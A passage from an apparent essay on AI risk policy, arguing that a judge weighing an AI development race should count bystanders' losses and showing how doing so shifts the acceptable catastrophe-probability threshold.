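The obvious objection to counting bystanders is that it only adds another estimate, and a judge could reach almost any verdict by choosing a suitable figure for their loss. The judge must decide how much bystanders would lose from a catastrophe and from delay, and perhaps whether to include people who haven't been born. If the loss to bystanders were 2,000 instead of 6,000, the threshold would be about 2.1%, and A's and B's estimates would again be on opposite sides of it.

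The judge can't avoid these choices, as the objection says. But leaving outsiders out is also a choice, because it sets their losses and benefits at zero, and it is surely the wrong one for a catastrophe that could kill them. Unlike the dispute over p, the dispute over how much to count other people's deaths is mostly about value, and A and B might settle it while still disagreeing about p. If they agreed on the figures in the table, the judge could reject the race without saying which of them was right about the risk.

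Including more people also does not push the threshold towards zero, as long as their benefits from AI grow in proportion to their losses. If the judge kept adding people with the same prospects as these outsiders, the threshold would approach about 0.65%. That is below A's estimate but above the superforecasters' 0.38%, so the judge would still need a reason to exclude the lower estimate before declaring the race too dangerous.
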